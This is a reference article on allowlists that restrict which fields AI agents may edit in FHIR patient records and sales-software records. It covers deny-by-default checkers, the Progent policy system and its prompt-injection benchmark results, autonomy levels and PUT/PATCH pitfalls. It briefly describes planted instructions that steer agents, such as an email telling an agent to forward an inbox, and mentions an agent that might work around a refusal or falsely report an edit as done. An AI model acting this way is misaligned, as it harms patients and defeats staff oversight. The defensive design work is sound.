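# Allowlists that limit what AI agents may change in health and business records

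## AI agents that edit records, and what an allowlist does

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools. Hospitals and companies have begun to give agents tools that read and change records, such as a patient's entry in a hospital system or a customer's entry in a sales database. An agent with such a tool can correct a phone number or cancel an appointment without staff typing anything. It can also overwrite the wrong field, because the model made a mistake or because somebody planted text that steered it. One safeguard is an allowlist, an explicit list of the record types and fields the agent may change. Ordinary software, with no AI in it, refuses every other change.

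### How many organizations use such agents

Surveys tend to ask about AI in general or about "agentic AI", and both categories include agents that only look things up, so their results reveal little about agents that can edit records. The most reliable figures on US hospitals come from a national survey that the American Hospital Association ran between April and October 2025. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) weighted the answers of 2,203 hospitals to represent the country. They found that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI. About 53% used it to help with scheduling and 32% had a chatbot for patients, the two uses closest to a front-desk agent. But the questionnaire's 16 uses don't include agents, and Richwine and colleagues class scheduling as predictive AI, so many of the scheduling tools probably forecast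 demand without booking appointments.

Few health organizations reported using AI agents in 2025. KLAS, a health software research firm, heard from more than 3,000 respondents that year. Of these, 17 mentioned agentic AI and one organization reported using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*. *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026) cites a December 2025 Microsoft study in which 3% of health system leaders were actively deploying agents and about 75% were piloting or exploring them.

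The most recent figure is much higher, and it comes from a vendor. Imprivata, which sells access management software to hospitals, commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 250 US health care leaders responsible for identity security and AI strategy. Fred Pennic (2026) reports in *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* that 28% had agents live in production, 44% were piloting them and 21% planned to deploy them within a year. Imprivata gains if hospitals worry about agents, and the respondents work at health systems and academic medical centers, so the 28% is not a share of all US hospitals and probably overstates how many have agents that can edit records. However, 72% of the same leaders said that staff at least occasionally deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval, so the survey may have missed agents that leaders didn't know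 about.

Products that write to the record are arriving. *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Oracle's new agent does "discrete" bedside charting, which means it enters values in separate fields of the hospital record rather than in a block of free text. More than half of the hospitals in the national survey use Epic's record system, and Epic is exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). All of these surveys cover only health care. AI agents can technically edit records in sales software too, because the big vendors document how any program with an account can update a record.

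### What makes a record structured

A structured record is a set of named fields, each with a type that fixes what kind of value it can hold. Health systems increasingly exchange such records in FHIR, a standard from HL7. Each kind of record in FHIR is called a resource type, and HL7's *Resource Patient* defines the type for patients. The field birthDate holds a single date, and gender holds one of four codes. Other fields can repeat, so a patient may have any number of names, addresses and contact details (stored in the field telecom). The short Patient record below is cut down from HL7's *Example Patient/example (JSON)*. Curly brackets enclose a group of fields, and square brackets enclose a list.

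```json
{
  "resourceType": "Patient",
  "name": [{ "given": ["Peter"], "family": "Chalmers" }],
  "birthDate": "1974-12-25",
  "telecom": [
    { "use": "work", "system": "phone", "value": "(03) 5555 6473" },
    { "use": "mobile", "system": "phone", "value": "(03) 3410 5613" }
  ],
  "address": [{ "use": "home", "postalCode": "3999", "city": "PleasantVille" }],
  "contact": [{
    "name": { "family": "du Marché" },
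    "telecom": [{ "system": "phone", "value": "+33 (237) 998327" }]
  }]
}
```

The name telecom occurs twice in the record. The first list holds the patient's own numbers, and the second, inside contact, holds the number of the next of kin. Software tells them apart by field path, which is the address of a value inside the record. The patient's details are at Patient.telecom and the next of kin's are at Patient.contact.telecom. A path can also point to one item in a list, counting from zero, so /telecom/1/value is the second entry, the patient's mobile number. An allowlist that permitted "telecom" without the full path would let an agent change the next of kin's number as well.

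Real records are more complicated than this one. FHIR lets implementers attach extra fields, called extensions, to almost any part of a record. HL7's full example also has a human-readable summary field that repeats the phone numbers and the address. The two copies of the address already differ, with "PeasantVille" in the summary and "PleasantVille" in the city field. An agent that updates only the telecom field leaves the old phone number in the summary.

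A contact in a sales system is flatter. This one follows the field names of Salesforce, a large vendor of sales software:

```json
{
  "Id": "contact-27",
  "LastName": "Okafor",
  "Phone": "555 0142",
  "MobilePhone": "555 0178",
  "AccountId": "account-9"
}
```

According to Salesforce's *Contact*, the Phone field holds up to 40 characters, and AccountId is a reference field, which holds the identifier of another record, here the customer account the person belongs to. Phone appears on screen as "Business Phone", and MobilePhone is a separate field, so the plain-English rule "the agent may change the phone number" is ambiguous.

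Type checks catch malformed values. For example, Oracle's interface for creating a patient requires an official name with both a given and a family part. But type checks accept a wrong name if it is correctly formed, and they don't restrict who may change it.

### How an agent changes a record

A language model only produces text, so a separate program carries out its actions. The program sends the model its standing instructions (the prompt), the user's message and a description of each tool. The model replies with a tool call, which consists of a tool name and arguments. To change a patient's phone number, for example, the call would name an update tool and include the patient's identifier and the new number. The program turns the call into a request to the record system, attaches the credentials of an account on that system, sends the request and returns the response to the model as text.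 Reading a record works the same way, but with a lookup tool.

The model then chooses its next step. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, describe this as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes, stops or hands over to a person. In their example, an agent handling a colonoscopy referral could identify the patient, offer open appointments, book one and trigger the preparation instructions. No person would step in unless the agent flagged a problem. They conclude that health care organizations must govern the systems an agent can write to as well as the quality of its answers.

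Telling an AI agent not to make a change doesn't prevent it from making that change. Suppose a sales agent's prompt includes the sentence "Never change the owner of an opportunity" (an opportunity is a sale in progress). The model receives that sentence, but the record system receives only a request and a set of credentials, and it checks whether that account may update opportunities. In Microsoft's Dynamics 365, that permission is enough to reassign an opportunity. Microsoft's *Opportunity table/entity reference* lists reassignment as an ordinary update to the owner property. If the model produces the call and the account has edit rights, the owner changes. The instruction is still worth keeping in the prompt because it makes such a call less likely.

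A model can make a forbidden call by mistake, for example by confusing two fields, or because of prompt injection, in which someone places text in an email, a form or a notes field and the model treats it as an instruction. In *Health care's emerging risk*, Bettelheim (2026) reports experts' warnings that an outsider could take over a hospital's agent this way, and that broad access to health records could lead to someone's orders being modified. However, the incidents in the article are leaks and intrusions, and none involves an altered patient record. In 2024, a transcription agent from the company Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation, then emailed a summary covering seven patients to 65 people. A list of permitted edits would not have prevented this, because the agent didn't change any records. Limits on what an agent can read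 and send have to be set separately.

### Allowlists, denylists and three principles from 1975

An allowlist moves the limit on what an agent may change from the prompt into software between the agent and the record. Each entry names a resource type, an operation such as update, and a field path. Before the record system saves an edit, a checker built from ordinary, non-AI software compares the edit with the entries. Under a rule called deny by default, the checker refuses the edit if any part of it has no matching entry. A denylist instead names the forbidden changes and allows everything else.

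An allowlist and a denylist can have the same effect when they are first written, but they treat fields added later differently. Suppose a company uses a denylist to stop its sales agent from changing the amount, discount and owner fields, and a month later an administrator adds a field for payment terms. The agent can now change payment terms, although nobody decided that it should. With an allowlist, it couldn't do so until somebody added that field to the list.

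The case for this default long predates language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credit E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965 and give two reasons for it. First, designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, and it is safer to deny access to those objects by default. Second, an error in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while an error in a list of exclusions tends to let something through, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

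When an agent makes the edits, refusals are a visible kind of failure only if the checker logs them and a person reads the log. A clerk whose edit fails will complain, but an agent may try another route or tell the patient that the change went through.

Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder value it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, and also because it leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. Deny by default blocks any change that isn't on the allowlist, but it doesn't limit how much the list permits. An allowlist with the single entry "update any field of Patient" blocks all other changes but still lets a front-desk agent change a birth date. Under least privilege, the list would include only the fields the agent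 needs to update for its job.

The third principle, complete mediation, is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder apply this to recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and they are wary of systems that remember an earlier approval instead of checking again. The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. It is the most demanding of the three for agents. If an agent has a bulk-import tool that can change the same records without going through the checker, the allowlist doesn't protect them from changes made with that tool. The checker also can't tell the agent's edits from a nurse's if the agent works through the nurse's login.

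The paper also describes a security problem that agents now pose, which is that the "intruder" in a shared system may be an otherwise legitimate user. A hospital deliberately gives its agent an account, and that account remains valid even after the model reads a malicious note.

### A front-desk agent and a sales agent

Two examples run through the rest of this reference. A clinic's front-desk agent answers patients who want to update their details or cancel a visit. A sales agent keeps customer records current after calls. Their allowlists are short:

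| Agent | Resource type | Operation | Field | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front desk | Patient | update | Patient.telecom | any valid contact detail |
| Front desk | Patient | update | Patient.address | any valid address |
| Front desk | Appointment | update | Appointment.status | "cancelled" only |
| Sales | Contact | update | Phone | any valid phone number |
| Sales | Opportunity | update | NextStep | text of up to 255 characters |

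The table doesn't list an opportunity's amount, discount or owner, so under deny by default the sales agent may not change them. MobilePhone is also unlisted, though a salesperson might well expect the agent to update it. Leaving it out will cause some false blocks, which are legitimate edits that the checker refuses, until somebody adds it. The opposite error is an unsafe accept, an edit that the checker allows but should have refused.

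The allowlist entry for appointments lets the example agent change only the status field, and only to "cancelled". HL7's *Resource Appointment* allows ten status codes, among them "fulfilled" and "entered-in-error", so an agent that could use any of them could record a visit that never happened. When the status becomes "cancelled", HL7 expects the participants' calendars to open up again, and the clinic's software can offer the slot to someone else. The agent can't set the status back to "booked", so a person has to correct a mistaken cancellation, perhaps after another patient has taken the slot. The agent also can't write the reason for a cancellation, which has its own field. HL7 notes that organizations often use that reason for billing, including to decide whether fees apply.

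The sales list has similar complications. Salesforce's *Opportunity* marks Amount and OwnerId as updatable, just like NextStep, so the platform's field definitions don't distinguish the harmless edit from the serious ones. Changing the owner also changes access, leaving the previous owner with read-only access, or the company's default level if that is higher. Discount is not a standard opportunity field, so a company that records discounts there has added its own field and chosen the name. When an opportunity has products attached, Salesforce calculates the amount as their sum. It then ignores any direct edit to Amount, without rejecting the request, and saves the other changes. An agent with write access to the product lines could therefore change the amount without editing the Amount field.

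## Deciding which records and fields the agent may change

An allowlist stays short if its authors start from the agent's tasks. If they start from the record type and work down its fields, almost every field of Patient looks like something a front desk might need one day. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the tasks in the words of the people who ask for them, such as "I have a new phone number". "Manage patient records" is too broad, because it doesn't rule out any field.
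2. For each task, write down the resource type and the operation (create, update or delete). Cancelling a visit is an update to an Appointment, so the agent doesn't need permission to delete appointments.
3. Write down the full path of every field the task changes.
4. Write down the values the agent may put in each field.
5. Write down whose records the agent may change.
6. For each entry, ask what happens if the edit is wrong, whether staff can undo it, and whether a person must approve it first.

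An allowlist should limit whose records the agent may change as well as which fields. An entry for Patient.telecom without that limit would let the agent change any patient's phone number. The front-desk agent should have access only to the signed-in patient's record, and the checker should take that patient's identifier from the sign-in system. If it took the identifier from the conversation, a caller could change someone else's number by giving that person's name. Parents and carers need a separate rule based on the clinic's record of who may act for whom.

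Hospitals have less practice with the sixth step. Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, argues that health care has decades of experience controlling who may see what, but that an agent's risk can't be described in those terms. Hughes would instead ask what the agent could break: whether the action is reversible, whether it touches a live system of record, and how far it spreads before a person sees it.

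Asking whether staff can undo a change involves several questions. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides recoverability into four parts: whether someone can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and whether its consequences stay bounded. The paper is about machines that act on patients' bodies, and Liu and Liu say the framework still needs empirical testing, but the four parts suit record edits too. When an agent cancels a visit by mistake, the patient can detect the error if the clinic sends a notice. Staff can interrupt the cancellation if the software holds the slot for an hour before offering it to others, and they can reverse it until somebody else books the slot. The damage stays bounded if the agent can cancel only the visits of one signed-in patient at a time.

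For the front-desk agent, the six steps give this table. The last two rows are tasks that the clinic considered and kept for staff.

| Task | Entry on the list | Whose record | If the edit is wrong | Can staff undo it? | Must a person approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New phone number or email | Update Patient.telecom, any valid contact detail | The signed-in patient's | Reminders and test results go to a stranger or to nobody | Yes, except for messages already sent | No |
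| New address | Update Patient.address, any valid address | The signed-in patient's | Letters go to the wrong home | Yes, except for letters already sent | No |
| Cancel a visit | Update Appointment.status, "cancelled" only | The signed-in patient's | The patient loses the slot | Only until someone else takes the slot | Only for procedures and specialist visits |
| Correct a birth date | None | None | Staff may confuse the patient with someone else | Yes, once somebody notices | Staff make the edit |
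| New number for next of kin | None | None | Staff call the wrong person in an emergency | Yes, but perhaps nobody notices until the emergency | Staff make the edit |

The clinic lets only staff change birth dates and next-of-kin numbers because errors in them can stay hidden for years, even though a birth date is as easy to restore as a phone number. The approval rule for specialist visits reflects a judgment about waiting times, so a clinic that can rebook everyone within a week might drop it.

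### How much of the record the list covers

In Release 5, the current version of FHIR, Patient has 16 fields of its own and inherits 8, such as the identifier and the human-readable summary, from more general types. Another 11 are nested inside the fields for contacts, languages and links to other records. The front-desk agent may change two of the 16 and none of the others. Appointment has 32 fields of its own and the same 8 inherited ones, and the agent may change one. Across both types, the agent may change 3 of 64 top-level fields, or just under 5%. The allowlist includes 2 of the 157 resource types that HL7 counts, slightly more than 1%.

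These shares show how much the agent cannot change, but they are a poor guide to the damage it can still do, since the three open fields include both of the clinic's main ways to contact a patient. The shares also depend on the version of the standard. HL7's *R6 Ballot (1st Full Ballot)*, a draft of the next release, lists 126 resource types and allows for others in separate specifications, so the agent's share of types would rise with no change in what it can do.

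The next release may change the field paths used in the list. HL7's *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)* allows changes that break compatibility with Release 5, and HL7 expects at least one more ballot. Even a small change can break an entry. Release 4 named the field for the reason behind a cancellation "cancelationReason", and Release 5 changed the spelling to "cancellationReason". An allowlist that keeps the old spelling wrongly blocks the agent from changing the field, while a denylist that keeps it leaves the field open to the agent. Whoever maintains the list should recheck every path when the record system changes version.

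### Task analysis, logs and policies written by a model

The table above came from task analysis, in which people who know the work write down what it requires. Each entry has a reason that somebody can defend later. But people forget tasks, which is how a field like MobilePhone gets left off the sales list.

Logs of past work are more useful for checking a draft allowlist than for creating one. They can reveal changes that the list should permit but doesn't. If front-desk staff changed mobile numbers 400 times last month and the draft doesn't permit that change, the list has a gap. But a log records what people did with the permissions they had, including their mistakes and workarounds. A clinic's log might show clerks correcting birth dates every week, but that doesn't mean an agent should be allowed to do it. Logs also miss rare tasks, and some systems record only that a user updated a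 patient, without naming the fields.

A language model can also write the policy, either once, as a draft for people to edit, or anew for each request. A policy written for each request can limit the agent to the changes that request needs. For example, an agent cancelling a patient's visit doesn't need to be able to change addresses. But the model writing the policy may be misled by the same planted text as the agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to tailor the limits to each request while avoiding this problem.

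### How Progent works

Progent sits between an agent and its tools and checks every tool call against a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule either allows or forbids calls to one tool, under conditions on the call's arguments. The conditions can compare values, test whether a value is in a list, check the length of a list or match a text pattern. Suppose the clinic's agent has a tool called update_appointment with the arguments patient and status. Two rules in Progent's notation might then be:

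```
allow update_appointment
  when { patient == "patient-12", status == "cancelled" }

forbid update_appointment
  when { not (status == "cancelled") },
  fallback request user inspection
```

Progent applies forbid rules before allow rules, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. With the first rule alone, it blocks a call to cancel another patient's visit because no rule allows it. The second rule blocks every status other than "cancelled", even if another rule allows it.

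When Progent refuses a tool call, its fallback can stop the agent, ask the user to decide, or return an error message in place of the tool's result. Shi and colleagues use the error message by default. The message gives the reason for the refusal, suggests trying other tools or arguments, and repeats the user's original task, so the agent can continue with the legitimate part of its work.

The policy changes during a task. A language model writes the first version from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, before the agent has read any outside text. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy may need an update without seeing what the tool returned. It reads the result and proposes a new policy only if it decides that an update may be needed.

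A solver, which is ordinary software that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, then compares the two policies. The new policy is a narrowing if it allows no tool call that the old one blocked. Otherwise it is an expansion. Progent applies narrowings automatically and holds expansions for approval. Suppose the old policy allowed only the status "cancelled", and the model proposes allowing "noshow" as well. The solver finds a "noshow" call that the old policy blocks and the new one allows, so the change is an expansion, even if the same update removes ten other permissions.

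This guarantees that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. One task is to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. This expansion needs approval. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name, and Progent applies this narrowing automatically. One of the emails then contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model follows the instruction and proposes allowing outgoing email, the solver flags another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

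### What the tests of Progent found

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, Slack, travel and office tasks while reading text that contains planted instructions. Attack success is the share of attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. It varied with how Progent handled changes to the policy:

| Handling of policy changes | Attack success on AgentDojo |
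|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| Model writes the first policy, which stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Progent accepts all changes automatically | 1.0% |
| Progent accepts narrowings and refuses expansions | Below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The headline result of 1.0% comes from a test in which Progent accepted every expansion without review, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, so the fall from 39.9% shows that the model wrote good policies under attack. The 0% result has the opposite weakness, because it assumes a reviewer who never approves an unlimited money transfer or a malicious address.

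Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. Only 6% of policy updates expanded the agent's permissions, so a reviewer would see few requests. In a simpler defense, a model picks the needed tools at the start and removes the rest. Agents completed fewer tasks with this defense than with Progent, and more attacks succeeded. It can only keep or remove whole tools, while Progent can also restrict a tool's arguments. This is a reason to list permitted fields and values rather than whole tools.

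On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Rules that people wrote by hand reduced attack success to zero. Shi and colleagues also tried attacks on the policy writer, such as planted instructions to allow all tools, but these raised attack success only slightly. The models in all these tests date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

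Neither benchmark involves patient records. Progent assumes that the user is honest and that attacks arrive only through the text the agent reads, but the user of a clinic's front-desk agent is a member of the public who may be impersonating a patient. If a model derives the policy from an impostor's request, the policy will permit what the impostor asked for, which is another reason to take the patient's identifier from the sign-in system. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs, such as a wrong phone number in a call to update the phone number.

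*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes an earlier version of Progent because people make errors when they write policies by hand and because the defense depended on the model to filter malicious instructions out of tool results. The solver addresses the second criticism only if someone reviews policy expansions. If Progent approves them all automatically, the defense depends on the model again.

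A clinic could combine the approaches by keeping a fixed list that people wrote and letting a model narrow it for each request. Progent supports fixed policies, called generic policies, which take priority over the model's. The combined policy can still allow more than the generic one, although Shi and colleagues state that it never does. Their algorithm passes any call the generic policy doesn't mention to the model's policy, which can allow it. Only the explicit forbid rules are a firm limit, so the generic policy works like a denylist. A clinic that wants its allowlist to be the outer limit should enforce it in a separate checker that refuses unlisted edits even if Progent allows them.

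### Levels of autonomy for clinical tasks

The sixth step of the procedure includes whether a person must approve an edit. In November 2026 the Journal of Medical Internet Research published a proposal that gives this decision a vocabulary. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, define five levels of clinical autonomy. Their subject is software that supports clinical decisions, so the front-desk examples in this table are an extension of it:

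| Level | Name | Front-desk example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The agent tells a patient when the visit is |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The agent suggests to a clerk that an address looks out of date |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The agent prepares a cancellation and a clerk confirms it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The agent cancels a visit by itself, within set limits |
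| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The agent manages a patient's follow-up visits over months and revises the plan itself |

The most important boundaries are between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A2, the software begins to prepare actions that are ready to execute, and a person must give informed approval of each one before release. At A3, this case-by-case approval is no longer required. A level applies to one action within one task, so the same agent can have several levels. The front-desk agent would be at A3 for phone numbers and at A2 for specialist visits.

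Liu and Liu propose recording the agent's permissions and operating conditions in an "automation scope of practice", a term that echoes the legal limits on what a nurse or pharmacist may do. A second document, the autonomy safety case, would link the agent's authority to evidence from its specific deployment and to the remaining risks. If a condition no longer holds, the organization withholds, downgrades or suspends the action. For example, if the clinic's sign-in system fails, the agent cannot establish whose record it may change, so cancellations should drop from A3 to A2 until the system is back.

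An allowlist sets out the permissions in such a record in a form that software can enforce. The operating conditions are harder to enforce because the software must be able to check whether they are met. It can look up whether a visit is with a specialist, but it can't detect whether a clerk confirming 200 edits an hour is reading them. Liu and Liu include controls for effective human review, but their examples only illustrate the classification, and they don't claim that delegated action is safe. They also treat greater autonomy as optional, so a clinic can keep a task at A1 or A2 permanently.

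*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, June 2026), which shares both authors with the paper above, shows how an organization might assign the limits. It breaks a workflow into tasks and sorts them into four tiers by clinical risk, ease of verification, time pressure and need for a physician's judgment. Follow-up scheduling is in the most delegated tier, where automation may proceed within institutional rules and with an audit trail, but a person handles any case that has missing data or falls outside the protocol. Chemotherapy dosing is in the tier for tasks that may not be delegated. Tasks move to a stricter tier when the patient is unstable, the data are unreliable or an error would be hard to reverse. This framework is also untested, and the paper presents its assignments as examples for local adaptation.

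### Refusals and additions to the list

The usual objection to a tight list, and a fair one, is that it stops useful work until somebody switches it off. Pan and colleagues expect friction and alert fatigue to limit their own safeguards, and they recommend monitoring how often clinicians override or bypass them. The Progent results only partly answer the objection, because they show that precise rules need not reduce task completion on a benchmark, but not how staff react to repeated refusals. Staff can also turn to unapproved AI, which most leaders in the Imprivata survey said already happens, and an unapproved agent may have no allowlist at all.

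The best remedy is to make refusals easy to resolve. When the checker refuses an edit, the software can queue it for a clerk to confirm or reject, which moves the task from A3 to A2 and still gets the patient's request done. Before launch, the clinic can find many of the missing entries by running the checker for a few weeks on edits that staff make themselves, recording what it would have refused without blocking anything. The clinic also needs a quick way to add entries, or people will ask for broad ones such as "all of Patient" to avoid asking twice.

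Progent's distinction between narrowing and expansion also works for the standing list. Anyone responsible for the agent should be able to remove an entry immediately, but adding one needs approval. Expansion includes adding a new field, permitting a new value for an existing field, or covering a wider group of patients.

The approver should be the person responsible for the records, such as the front-desk manager for contact details or the head of sales operations for customer contacts. The developer should confirm that the path matches only the intended field, but shouldn't approve the addition alone, because developers see when the allowlist refuses an edit but rarely see the consequences of a bad one. Pan and colleagues want a committee with members from clinical leadership, informatics, safety and legal or compliance to approve the use of AI in each workflow. A committee is sensible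 for a first deployment and for any field that affects treatment or fees, but would be too slow for adding a second phone number.

Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that the American Medical Association's new framework requires agentic AI to earn clinical authority through evidence. The useful evidence for adding a field is answers to the six steps, a sample of refused edits that staff have traced to genuine requests, and a test showing that the new entry doesn't let the agent change anything else. A raw count of refusals isn't enough, because someone who plants instructions in messages to the agent can generate hundreds of refused attempts to change a field, and these look like genuine requests in the log.

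Adding MobilePhone to the fields the sales agent may update needs little more justification than a few dozen genuine refusals, because a wrong number leads to a failed call and a salesperson can correct it. The approver should ask the billing team before letting the front-desk agent write the reason for a cancellation, because that reason can affect fees even though the field looks harmless. The approver might then permit only the reason codes that never lead to a charge.

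Approvals should also expire. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes a table for recording what AI agents may do in security work, and notes that other departments can use the same columns. Each row names an accountable person, the point at which a person can approve, override or roll back an action, the remaining risk, the events that reopen the decision, and an expiry date. For the clinic, the events that reopen a decision would include a new version of the record system, a change of model and any wrong edit that reached a patient. When an entry expires without renewal, the checker refuses the edit again, and the clinic finds out whether anyone still needs it.

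## Choosing the form in which the agent submits an edit

An allowlist entry such as "update Patient.telecom" is easy to enforce only if the checker can determine which fields an edit will change, and that depends on the form of the edit. An agent can resend the whole record, send only the fields that change, send a list of operations, or call a tool that makes only one kind of change. The examples below all change a mobile number. For Peter Chalmers, the clinic patient, the new number is (03) 5555 0199 and the record identifier is patient-12.

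### Full replacement

FHIR systems and many business systems receive edits over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Each HTTP request starts with a method, and the method for full replacement is PUT. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), in *PUT*, define it as a request to create a record or replace its contents with those in the message. To change one phone number, the agent has to send everything:

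```
PUT /Patient/patient-12

{
  "resourceType": "Patient",
  "id": "patient-12",
  "name": [{ "given": ["Peter"], "family": "Chalmers" }],
  "birthDate": "1974-12-25",
  "telecom": [
    { "use": "work", "system": "phone", "value": "(03) 5555 6473" },
    { "use": "mobile", "system": "phone", "value": "(03) 5555 0199" }
  ],
  "address": [{ "use": "home", "postalCode": "3999", "city": "PleasantVille" }],
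  "contact": [{
    "name": { "family": "du Marché" },
    "telecom": [{ "system": "phone", "value": "+33 (237) 998327" }]
  }]
}
```

This message doesn't mark the mobile number as the field that changed, so the checker has to fetch the stored record, compare the two versions field by field, and count missing fields as deletions. The documentation for the FHIR server of Couchbase, a database company, warns that PUT removes any field that isn't in the message.

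Some systems don't follow this rule. Sahin and Arcuri (2026), in *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios*, ran an automated testing tool on 36 open-source web interfaces and found 9 in which PUT made only a partial update. On such a system, an agent that tries to delete an old number by leaving it out of the request may get a success message while the number stays in the record.

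PUT can also create records, because HL7 lets a FHIR server accept a PUT to an identifier that doesn't exist yet. An agent with permission only to update patient records could therefore create a new one by getting the identifier wrong. The checker should confirm that the record exists before it treats a PUT as an update.

With full replacement, a language model must also copy every unchanged value correctly. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ContractRL* on a related task, repairing faulty tool calls. Given the same error reports, models that rewrote the whole call made an average of 0.19 unintended edits per case, compared with 0.05 for models that wrote a patch and 0.02 for the paper's own method, which also filters out forbidden operations. Rewriting took about 137 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 45 for ordinary patches and 34 for the paper's method. But the rewritten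 calls worked slightly more often than the ordinary patches, 91.5% of the time compared with 90.8%. The models were small, and a larger one would probably copy more accurately, but a real patient record is also much longer than a tool call.

### How a filtered read can erase a record

Agents often read only part of a record, to save tokens or to keep private details away from the model. In FHIR, a program can do this by naming the fields it wants. Suppose the front-desk agent asks for telecom alone:

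```
GET /Patient/patient-12?_elements=telecom

{
  "resourceType": "Patient",
  "id": "patient-12",
  "meta": { "tag": [{ "code": "SUBSETTED" }] },
  "telecom": [
    { "use": "work", "system": "phone", "value": "(03) 5555 6473" },
    { "use": "mobile", "system": "phone", "value": "(03) 3410 5613" }
  ]
}
```

The agent changes the mobile number and sends this version back with PUT. Leaving aside the identifier and other housekeeping fields, the record changes like this:

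| Field | Values before | Values after |
|---|---|---|
| name | 2 | 0 |
| birthDate | 1 | 0 |
| telecom | 6 | 6 |
| address | 3 | 0 |
| contact | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 6 |

The agent changed the intended value but also erased nine others, in four of the record's five fields. FHIR doesn't require any of those four fields, so the result is still a valid Patient record, although a system with stricter rules might reject it.

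HL7 warns that a partial record is not a suitable base for an update and recommends that servers mark partial records with the tag SUBSETTED. But HL7 lets servers accept updates that carry the tag, and a model that rewrites the record may drop the tag.

The allowlist prevents this loss only if the checker compares the PUT with the complete stored record. It then finds four forbidden deletions and refuses the edit. A checker that looks only at the fields in the message finds telecom, which is on the list, and allows the edit.

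A program that reads the whole record before replacing it can still erase data, because it may discard fields it doesn't recognize. Google's *Standard methods*, part of the company's design guidance for web interfaces, gives the example of a program that updates a book by sending its title and author. Google later adds a rating field to books, and the old program's next PUT, a request that replaces the whole record, erases the rating. For this reason, Google's interfaces generally don't support PUT.

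### Version checks

Full replacement can also undo someone else's work. Suppose the agent reads Chalmers's record, a clerk corrects the address, and the agent then sends back its copy with the new phone number and the old address. The agent's copy overwrites the clerk's correction, an error programmers call a lost update.

A version check prevents this. When a FHIR server returns a record, it can attach a version label called an ETag, such as `W/"23"`. The agent's program includes that label in its edit:

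```
PUT /Patient/patient-12
If-Match: W/"23"
```

If the clerk's correction has already moved the record to version 24, the labels don't match, so the server returns error 412 and saves nothing. The check also ensures that the server changes the same version of the record that the checker compared with the edit.

Support for version checks varies. HL7 makes versioning optional because many existing systems can't easily add it. Each server's capability statement lists how far it supports versioning, and a server may refuse edits that don't include a label. The NHS's *How resources are updated on Spine endpoints using the ReST API* describes how the label is used to manage conflicting updates to national records in England. HAPI FHIR's *REST Operations*, which documents a widely used open-source server, gives the error code for a conflict as 409 instead of 412, so the agent's program should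 handle both.

After a conflict, the program should read the record again and rebuild the edit. An agent told only that its version label is out of date might resend the same edit with the new label, which would defeat the check. In *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)*, Jurkovikj (2026) proposes a standard that would forbid this kind of retry, require servers to refuse edits without a label, and apply the check to background jobs and administrators' tools. The proposal is one person's draft, so few systems are likely to follow it yet.

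A version check doesn't prevent the loss from a filtered read. FHIR takes the label from the record's version number, so the filtered view has the same label as the whole record. If nobody else has edited the record since the read, the labels match and the server erases the nine values.

### JSON Merge Patch

The alternative to PUT is PATCH, a method that Dusseault and Snell (2010), in *PATCH Method for HTTP*, proposed because PUT allowed only complete replacement. PATCH doesn't fix the format of the edit. JSON Merge Patch, which Hoffman and Snell (2014), in *JSON Merge Patch*, define, is the simplest common format. The patch looks like the record but contains only the fields to change. On the sales contact from the earlier example, a new mobile number takes one line:

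```json
{ "MobilePhone": "555 0199" }
```

The receiving system leaves absent fields alone. The special value null means "delete this field", so a small difference in the patch can have a large effect:

| Merge patch | Effect on the contact |
|---|---|
| `{ "MobilePhone": "555 0199" }` | Replaces the mobile number |
| `{ "MobilePhone": null }` | Deletes the mobile number |
| `{ }` | Changes nothing |
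| `null` | Replaces the whole record with null |

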